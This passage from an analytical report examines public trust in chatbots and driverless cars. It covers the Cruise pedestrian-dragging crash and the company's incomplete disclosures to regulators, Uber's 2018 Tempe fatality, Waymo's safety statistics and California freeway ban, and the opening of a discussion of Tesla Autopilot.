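Public distrust of driverless cars matters commercially even if riders don't share it, because people who never ride can still vote. In the YouGov survey, 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town and 31% supported it. 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars.

### Chatbots, trusted less and used more

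The gap between trust and use is easier to see with chatbots, which far more people have tried. In *The AI Trust Report*, published by the polling company Morning Consult, Laughlin (2026) reports that the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, when another 27% trusted it only a little. Laughlin also reports that the share who said they used chatbots grew from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The 63% with little or no trust and the 49% who used chatbots add up to 112%, so if both surveys are accurate, at least 12% of adults use chatbots while trusting AI little or not at all.

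Morning Consult also tracks net trust (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) for ten AI brands. The average rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to a peak of 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

These scores come from asking whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing", which concerns the company's motives more than the quality of its product. Someone who thinks a chatbot's maker would sell their data may still use the chatbot because it writes excellent cover letters.

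Laughlin links the decline to a run of bad news in late 2025, which included deepfakes, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and layoffs that companies attributed to AI. With so many stories at once, the survey can't isolate the effect of any single failure. Seven of the ten brands lost net trust over the year to April 2026, with xAI down 5.5 points, but Google's Gemini gained 6, so spillover between brands was not strong enough to outweigh everything else.

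Comparing countries comes slightly closer to using a control group. Net trust in ChatGPT fell by 1.4 points in the United States over that year and by 6.5 in Australia, while it rose by 4.5 in Germany and 9.9 in India. A decline in ChatGPT's quality should have affected all four countries, so local news and politics probably played a large part. Within the United States, Democrats and Republicans could use the same chatbots, but net trust in AI brands fell from more than 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026 among Democrats and stayed near 18 among Republicans.

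## Cruise: from one pedestrian injury to the end of a robotaxi service

Fear of self-driving cars did not rise in AAA's first survey after the Cruise crash, but by then Cruise had already taken its driverless taxis off the road across the United States. The company's regulators and its owner, General Motors (GM), decided what happened to the service. Most of the public evidence about the events comes from a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and then released. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash for an appendix.

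### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in downtown San Francisco. When the light turned green, a woman was crossing the street on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour. The Nissan's driver had not braked, and fled soon afterward.

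The impact carried her onto the Nissan's roof and threw her into the taxi's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her only if it had issued a brake command by the time she landed. It issued the command half a second too late, and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour when it hit her. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because even drivers who expect a hazard typically take more than a second to respond. Exponent did find one weakness in the taxi's planning. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, but it did not allow for a collision between them that might throw her into the taxi's path.

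The taxi's worse failure came after it ran over the woman and stopped. Within a tenth of a second, it began to move again with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles an hour and dragging her about 20 feet. It finally stopped almost nine seconds after it first hit her.

Cruise's engineers had designed this second movement as a safety measure. California requires a driverless car in trouble to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a safe, controlled stop, and a car that sits in a traffic lane after a light scrape may cause another crash. The software's response therefore depended on its estimate of a collision's severity. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the taxi should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side impact, which the software rated as less severe, the taxi would pull over to the outermost lane. Pulling over makes sense when a car has brushed against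 something, but it is very dangerous when someone may be under the wheels.

The software chose the wrong response because it misjudged where the taxi had hit her. It estimated the point of impact from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before the collision, the taxi's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact. A mapping error then contributed to the dragging. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but Cruise's digital map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

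The taxi finally stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction, and not because it had detected a person. Otherwise, the taxi might have gone on looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

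Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. One injury does not show that its cars drove worse than people do, but any car in the fleet could have dragged another person who ended up on the ground in front of it.

### What Cruise disclosed, and to whom

The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement didn't mention a second vehicle. Within minutes, Cruise had a video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first, and its executives became preoccupied with correcting the story. The statement they published at 12:53 a.m. described the hit-and-run but not the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any of the executives knew about the dragging by then, although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood.

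At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a chat channel that the taxi had driven on after stopping. When one of them asked whether the pedestrian was under it at the time, Wood replied, "I believe so." Luu's notes on the report list meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 at which staff discussed the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise briefed any regulator.

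The senior leaders at the 6:45 meeting decided not to amend the public statement or show reporters the full video. One employee described them as leaning toward not sharing the video "unless we're backed into a corner". Cruise's communications staff were still telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

Cruise planned to be more open with regulators. Its staff would play a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. In notes from preparations for a meeting with NHTSA, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But at the meeting, Wood played the video from a home computer with a bad internet connection, and it kept freezing or going blank. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The NHTSA officials thanked the company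 and said the video was worth a thousand words. Afterward a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again.

Accounts of the California DMV's briefing, an hour later, still conflict. The department maintains that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended recalled showing the full version, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel judged that Wood had probably played the full video, or tried to, but that the officials may well have been unable to see the dragging. Later that day Wood showed the same video to city officials without technical trouble. They noticed the taxi's second movement and got answers to their questions about it.

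| Audience | What Cruise first told or showed them | When they saw or received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended before the taxi hit the woman | Cruise did not share it |
| NHTSA | An interrupted video, on October 3 | October 3 |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, on October 3 | October 3 |
| California DMV | A video whose length is in dispute, on October 3 | October 13 |
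| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call on October 3 that left out the dragging | October 19 |

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were also incomplete. The agency requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it to company lawyers who did know, but nobody discussed adding it. In the second report, a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It included the dragging only in its third report, in early November, after GM urged it to.

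On October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering staff also asked whether the company should ground the fleet until they could fix the software. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. The cars stayed in service for another three weeks.

On October 6, Forbes reported a local politician's claim that the taxi had dragged the woman, and Cruise chose not to respond. The DMV, which had heard about the taxi's second movement from another agency, asked for the full video on October 10. Three days later, Cruise showed the DMV a longer recording that lacked the clearest camera angles, and uploaded the full video only after officials objected. At a meeting on October 16, DMV officials accused the company of misleading them.

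The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits indefinitely on October 24. The California DMV (2023) wrote that the dragging indicated that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely to a crash involving a pedestrian. It also wrote that on October 3 Cruise had failed to disclose the car's second movement, and that this made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise insisted the same day that it had shown the department the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023).

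### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Its best argument against intent is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the afternoon of October 3, which would have been strange if the company was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

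One employee recalled hearing that a colleague left the DMV meeting saying something like "we dodged a bullet", because the officials hadn't noticed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel answered that relief after the meeting doesn't prove that anyone had planned to hide the dragging. That is fair, but some employees may still have realized that the DMV had missed it and chosen not to correct the misunderstanding.

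In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questioned the investigation's scope and independence. Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise. The firm quoted Cruise's internal messages at length but revealed nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about GM's dealings with Cruise, even though GM had pressed for the fuller report to NHTSA. Some employees were unavailable for interviews, in part because of the layoffs that followed the suspension. Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's analysis, including the number of cameras on the car. Quinn Emanuel acknowledged that it did not interview any of the regulators who said Cruise had misled them.

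Smith mainly objected to how Cruise treated the press and public, which he thought became intentional at some point. The evidence of intent is much stronger here than for Cruise's treatment of regulators. Cruise's leaders knew that the public account was incomplete, discussed correcting it and decided not to. The vice president for communications argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press", but Smith pointed out that it had already given them a misleading account.

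He also objected to talk of "restoring" trust in Cruise because it blurred the difference between being trusted and being trustworthy. Lee and See's idea of calibration depends on the same distinction.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company admitted responsibility in November 2024 for a charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. This admission is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. The charge concerned a written report, whereas the firm based its argument for good faith mainly on the briefings and the video. Prosecutors accepted that Cruise employees had tried to show NHTSA the dragging. Cruise settled the case without a trial, so no court tested the evidence of intent.

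### Fines, departures and the end of funding

On October 27, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless service in every city. Tests with safety drivers continued at first, but Cruise later stopped those too, along with manual driving. On November 2, it filed a recall of 950 cars to update their software. The company said the update would have kept the taxi still after it hit the woman.

Most of the leaders involved soon left. Nine people departed in December 2023, including senior figures in the legal, government affairs and safety teams. Cruise laid off 24% of its staff on December 14. By late January, the chief product officer, the vice president for communications and Vogt had also left.

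In December 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides in driverless cars, ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face a penalty for withholding information and making misleading public comments. Fortune (2023) reported that the fine could reach about $1.5 million. Cruise offered $75,000. In January 2024 a CPUC judge asked why Cruise shouldn't pay $112,500 instead, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details.

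Cruise agreed to that sum, and the commission approved the settlement on June 20, 2024, according to *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024). Claims Journal (2024) called the sum the maximum penalty allowed, although the judge had also mentioned other laws under which the commission might set a different amount. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, and Cruise had paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

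The federal penalties were larger. According to Fortune (2024), NHTSA announced a $1.5 million civil penalty against Cruise on September 30, 2024, for not fully reporting the crash. *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*, from Transport Topics, says Cruise also had to send the agency regular reports and meet its officials every quarter. The settlement with federal prosecutors in November added a $500,000 criminal fine and let them revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms within three years.

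These three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise failed to disclose rather than for the crash. On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own and concentrate on driver assistance, including Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

### Why the service ended

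The crash started Cruise's collapse, but the company developed a fix for the fault within a month, so the injury alone doesn't explain why the business closed. Cruise's incomplete disclosures, its earlier incidents, the city's opposition and GM's costs could all have contributed. Any explanation also has to cover two separate decisions, the DMV's suspension in October 2023 and GM's withdrawal nearly 14 months later.

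The DMV's order is good evidence that the injury mattered in its own right. The DMV's doubts about how the cars behaved after hitting a pedestrian would have applied even if Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting. NHTSA received the full video the day after the crash and still opened an investigation, so regulators who could see what had happened were also worried about the driving.

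The injury explains the timing of the suspension less well. The DMV had the full video on October 13 but let the cars keep operating for another 11 days. A Cruise employee's message from the evening of October 16 said a DMV official was still talking about closing out the crash before moving on to Cruise's plans for a larger fleet. An agency may need 11 days to prepare a suspension order, but the message suggests that the DMV had not yet decided to issue one after seeing the dragging.

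Cruise's disclosures better explain why the DMV's attitude hardened. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". On October 23, a political consultant relayed word from the governor's office that the DMV was furious because it didn't believe it had seen the full video. Before it would consider reinstating the permits, the DMV also required Cruise to explain why it had not initially shared complete data, a condition that a software update could not meet.

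However, the consultant's account was secondhand, and Cruise had hired the law firm to examine its disclosures, not the safety of its cars, so the firm was more likely to find the cause in the disclosures. The DMV's internal emails and drafts would be better evidence, because they could show whether officials were considering a suspension before they felt misled. It would also help to know how the DMV treated another company that reported an equally serious crash in full on the first day.

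Before October, the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its taxis collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on, according to InsideEVs. San Francisco had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements and let driverless services grow only in steps, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). The commission still let Cruise expand. In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), a draft decision for a June meeting, CPUC staff had found that the company met the requirements.

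This history probably left Cruise with less goodwill, and NHTSA's investigation covered three other incidents involving pedestrians. But the history was probably not the deciding factor in the suspension. The DMV's director was scheduled to visit Cruise's offices the day after the crash to discuss a larger fleet, and the department's order cited no earlier incident. The city's objections applied to driverless cars in general, yet Waymo kept growing. The DMV's internal records could show whether officials discussed the fire truck crash when they decided on the suspension. If they treated October 2 as the last in a series of failures, the case is weaker evidence of the effect of a single failure.

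GM's costs are the most direct explanation for its withdrawal, though they can't explain the suspension. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion from its operations since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. That article put GM's investment at $2.4 billion, whereas Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) put it at more than $10 billion. GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by leaving, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. At that rate, one day's savings would exceed the total Cruise paid in all three penalties. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that building and maintaining a robotaxi business took "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans*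 (2024). GM was also scaling back its plans for electric vehicles.

But the crash probably made those costs harder to justify. The suspension and the national pause cut off income from driverless rides and delayed any return on GM's money while Waymo expanded. GM cited the "increasingly competitive robotaxi market" as a reason to leave. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* described the market as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls" for the company. GM's internal forecasts from before October 2023 could help separate the two causes. If GM had planned to keep funding Cruise for many more years, the crash and the suspension probably changed its mind. If it was already looking for a way out, they may only have hastened its exit.

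## Uber and Waymo: two other driverless-car records

The amount of harm evidently doesn't determine what happens to a driverless-car service. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian. Five years earlier, one of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian, yet Uber kept its self-driving unit for more than two and a half more years. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has kept growing despite three fatal crashes that involved its cars, but in November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways over incidents in which nobody was hurt.

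### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles an hour as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own software. It was not yet driverless, because a safety driver sat at the wheel, but the software was doing all the driving.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents without assigning legal blame. The detailed crash timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

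| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
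| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed only about 140 feet to stop, even within the software's limits on how hard it could brake.

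The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed a one-second delay in which the software could check the danger or the safety driver could take over. The car didn't warn the driver during that second. By the end of it, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber hadn't designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber turned both off whenever its software was driving.

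The last safeguard was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact, and named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause.

The NTSB also listed several failings by Uber as contributing causes, and attributed them to an "inadequate safety culture". The company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, rarely checked its camera footage of drivers, and lacked staff with a background in safety management. The NTSB's other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

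The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. A company that relies on one person as its last safeguard should expect such lapses. The death is therefore strong evidence against Uber's testing program as a whole, not only against the software or the driver.

### Uber's pause, return and exit

Uber halted its road tests in every city the next day. On March 26, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's testing in the state, and in May Uber closed its Arizona operation. Uber had reported two million test miles by December 2017 and had probably driven close to three million by the time of the crash. Under the Poisson model, a first death after so few miles is a real warning sign. The software was probably even less safe than that mileage implied, because safety drivers could take over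 when it failed to handle a situation.

Arizona's governor treated the death as one company's failure, so the state responded severely to Uber but only mildly to its competitors, even though surveys showed more fear of self-driving cars in general. More than a year and a half later, the NTSB criticized Arizona for still having no process to review companies' safety plans before they tested.

Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with a much smaller program. Two employees rode in each car, and the company kept to low speeds, daylight and good weather. According to the NTSB, the revised software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and could brake hard to make a crash it couldn't prevent less severe. Uber also left Volvo's safety systems on and monitored its drivers' attention in real time.

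Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That was an easy test to pass, because the engineers already knew the details of the crash. The second employee and the Volvo systems were better reasons for confidence, because they could help with undiscovered faults.

In December 2020, Uber handed the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and agreed to invest $400 million in Aurora. Uber was losing money, and the pandemic had cut demand for its rides, so the death was probably not the main reason for the sale. But the death had halted the unit's road testing for nine months, and testing then resumed on a small scale while competitors expanded. Like Cruise, Uber gave up on building its own robotaxis after both a severe failure and a long period of heavy spending, so it is hard to say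 how much the failure alone contributed.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, it had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about 3 instead of 58).

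Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. Its figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives extra weight to the neighborhoods where its taxis drive most. Waymo also assumes that 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them.

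This last adjustment favors Waymo, but without it Waymo would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an air bag went off, and it made no adjustment for unreported crashes in that comparison.

Independent research by the IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers decided for themselves which crashes a person would normally report to the police. The results for all such crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The IIHS couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage.

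Waymo's record is strong evidence that its taxis injure fewer people on city streets, but it can't settle disputes about freeway safety or how often the cars will kill someone. Waymo has driven too few miles for a useful comparison on freeways, and for the same reason it doesn't compare deaths separately.

### Deaths involving a Waymo

Nobody has established that a Waymo's driving caused a death. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a review by a Texas law firm, found three fatal crashes involving the company's driverless cars through August 2026. The firm represents people injured by robotaxis, so it has a reason to look for fault, but it concluded only that the causes were unproven.

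NBC Bay Area reported that a vehicle rear-ended a Waymo in a multi-car collision in San Francisco in January 2025. Initial accounts did not blame the Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcycle hit the back corner of a Waymo that had slowed to turn into a parking lot in Tempe, according to the company. A second vehicle then hit the rider, and police later sought a hit-and-run charge against its driver.

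The most recent death, in Dallas in August 2026, resembled the Cruise crash. Police told CBS News that another car had hit the man first (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The impact threw him about 30 feet into the Waymo's lane, according to EVWire, but the Waymo had already slowed to about five miles an hour. Waymo said its car stopped immediately after he hit its side. If that account is right, the car avoided both of the Cruise taxi's failures by braking early and staying stopped. The account depends heavily on Waymo's report and preliminary police findings.

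Waymo's three fatal crashes in 270 million miles are not comparable to the roughly three deaths that the average human death rate would produce over that distance. The human rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's three include any fatal crash in which someone or something hit one of its cars.

Police do sometimes blame the Waymo in less serious crashes. An Arizona television station reviewed 71 crashes that police had documented in the Phoenix area and found that officers blamed the Waymo in 13% of them, or about nine, according to Boing Boing (2025).

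### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. Some Waymos stopped for a bus, or began to, and then drove on with the lights still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Federal officials began an investigation in October 2025. Waymo filed a recall in December, after it had updated the software in the affected cars.

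By January 14, 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 alleged violations by Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, according to The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*. An earlier count was 19. The later total may include violations from before the update meant to fix the problem, so the increase doesn't prove that the fix failed. But a car that passes a stopped school bus could kill a child, so even one violation after the fix would be serious.

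On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road between two vehicles waiting in line, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo was traveling at 17 miles an hour, below the limit of 25. It slowed to under 6 before hitting her, the company said in Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). The girl had minor injuries and walked to the curb.

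Waymo notified NHTSA the same day. The agency opened an investigation five days later, and the NTSB began its own. By March the NTSB had not determined the cause. A careful human driver might have slowed even more beside a line of cars at school drop-off time. Still, the car braked, stopped almost immediately and stayed near the scene while a remote worker called 911. It behaved far better after the collision than Cruise's taxi had.

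Billy Riggs, who directs a program on automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo lacked "a great track record of being overtly transparent with their data" (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). He was referring to a December 2025 incident in which many Waymo cars blocked streets.

Waymo kept carrying passengers throughout these investigations. In February 2026, Peña testified that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, and by November it was providing more than half a million a week on surface streets alone. This growth shows that the incidents didn't cause a collapse in use, but it doesn't show that riders ignored them. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February and had 13 operating areas by November, so demand in new cities could have hidden a fall in the old ones.

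### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The first problems came in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, 2026, when six Waymos drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and staff handled closures.

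On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for roadwork. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. Because Waymo owned every car, it carried out the recall by updating its own software.

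The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, slowed them down when they might be in one, and changed how they responded to emergency vehicles there. Waymo told NHTSA that freeway driving had begun to resume on June 25 and that all the cars had the new software by June 29. According to news reports, freeway rides returned in late July, so the earlier driving may not have included passengers.

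The fix didn't solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Nobody was hurt in either incident, and no car hit anything.

On November 11, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both passenger service and testing, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". A department spokesperson told KQED that the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the steps Waymo had taken after May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

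The order became public on November 17, and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reported that service on surface streets continued everywhere and that Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. As of November 19, the ban was still in force, with no date for the return of freeway rides. To end it, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

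### A repeated failure without injuries

A car that enters a construction zone at speed could kill a road worker, so these incidents count as severe failures even though nobody was hurt. But the danger was just as great in May, when the DMV left Waymo's permit unchanged. By November, the company had recalled its cars, installed an update and returned to the freeway. Its cars had also driven into another construction zone.

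A first failure reveals a fault in the software, but a similar failure after a fix also casts doubt on the company's ability to find faults and test its repairs. For a regulator who relied on Waymo's internal safety review of each update, the November incidents were evidence about that review as well as the cars. The case against Waymo is stronger if the April incidents count, because the company had by then tried two sets of improvements.

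Waymo could reply that the failures had different causes. In April its cars missed signs for closed ramps, and in May they drove between cones. Waymo hasn't published the cause of the Burlingame incident, and the police cars in San Francisco were not in a construction zone. A patch may fix one fault and leave another. That would partly defend the engineers, but it would also suggest that the software can fail in more ways around freeway construction than Waymo realized when it resumed service.

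Repeated failures can't fully explain the ban, because the school-bus violations were repeated too and led only to investigations and a recall. The difference may be that the California DMV has the legal power to change a robotaxi's permit, while a school district can complain but lacks that power. The DMV had also gained explicit power in April 2026 to limit where a company's cars may drive.

That new option may also explain why the ban was so narrow. The Cruise taxi's fault could have injured someone on any street, whereas the DMV's evidence against Waymo came from freeways. The DMV had also accused Cruise of withholding information, but its public reasons for restricting Waymo included no such complaint. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, they can't show how much leniency a company earns by being open.

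The freeway restriction fits the evidence reasonably well. Waymo's good record comes from surface streets, so it gives little reason to trust the cars on freeways, and the freeway failures are weak evidence against most city driving. They still have some relevance there, because city streets also have cones, road workers and police cars that the same software has to recognize. If Waymo finds that the fault affects more than freeways, a freeway ban will have been too narrow.

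### Whether society will accept a death

In October 2025, the journalist Kirsten Korosec asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, to imagine that robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall but that a Waymo was involved in a fatal crash. Korosec then asked whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot. "I think that society will," Mawakana answered, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that companies must meet a high safety standard and be open about their records. She also said people at Waymo discuss when, not whether, such a crash will happen.

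Her prediction has some support. Uber was testing again nine months after Herzberg's death, and Waymo's service kept running after three fatal crashes. But Uber resumed testing only on a small scale, and the public had other people to blame for the deaths involving Waymo. None of these cases shows how people would react if a Waymo with nobody at the wheel clearly caused a death.

Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher who questioned Waymo's mileage figures, doubts that a better safety record than human drivers' will be enough for robotaxis to expand. Reimer wasn't responding to Mawakana, but told Sataua that people expect the technology to work perfectly and want robots to outperform humans. Reimer said that to expand, robotaxis have "gotta be magnitudes safer". On this view, the public could refuse to accept a death even if the company had prevented many others. Reimer also thinks companies would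 earn more trust by being frank about the technology's limits, including its dependence on remote staff, which is close to Mawakana's own call for openness.

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, although Korosec's question assumed that robotaxis had already reduced deaths. The large reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but after a fatal crash the company would have to defend itself with a forecast instead of a direct comparison of death rates. The people it most needed to persuade might include pedestrians and road workers, who never chose to take part.

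Riders, regulators and the company's owner would also each decide for themselves. Mawakana's prediction is most plausible for a death that comes without warning, that a human driver might also have caused, and that Waymo reports fully on the first day. It would be much less plausible if a Waymo killed a worker in a freeway construction zone, because regulators and the company already knew its cars had entered such zones three times in 2026.

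## Tesla Autopilot and the Boeing 737 MAX: automation kept in use after fatal crashes

Unlike Waymo's taxis, Tesla's Autopilot and the flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX each relied on a human at the controls, who could be blamed for a crash. The 737 MAX kept flying for four and a half months after its first fatal crash, until a second crash grounded it for 20 months. Tesla kept selling Autopilot for almost ten years after a driver died while using it in Florida.

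### What Autopilot does

Autopilot combines two features, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Autosteer detects lane markings and nearby vehicles, and keeps the car in its lane. To check that the driver is supervising, the car senses force on the steering wheel and, in some models, uses a camera in the cabin. If the driver ignores its warnings, Autopilot eventually shuts off.

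### From the Florida death to the recall

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Neither Brown nor the car braked. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. It also reported that Teslas had crashed almost 40% less often per mile after the company installed Autosteer.

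Quality Control Systems, a statistical consultancy, sued for the data behind that figure and published its own analysis in 2019. Most of the 43,781 cars lacked complete mileage records from before the Autosteer installation. Counting all the earlier crashes but only some of the earlier miles makes the old crash rate look too high and the new one look like an improvement. In the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59%. Those cars may not have been typical, so the rise doesn't prove that Autosteer caused crashes, but the 40% figure was no longer good evidence that it prevented them. NHTSA had said in 2018 that it never assessed how effective Autosteer was.

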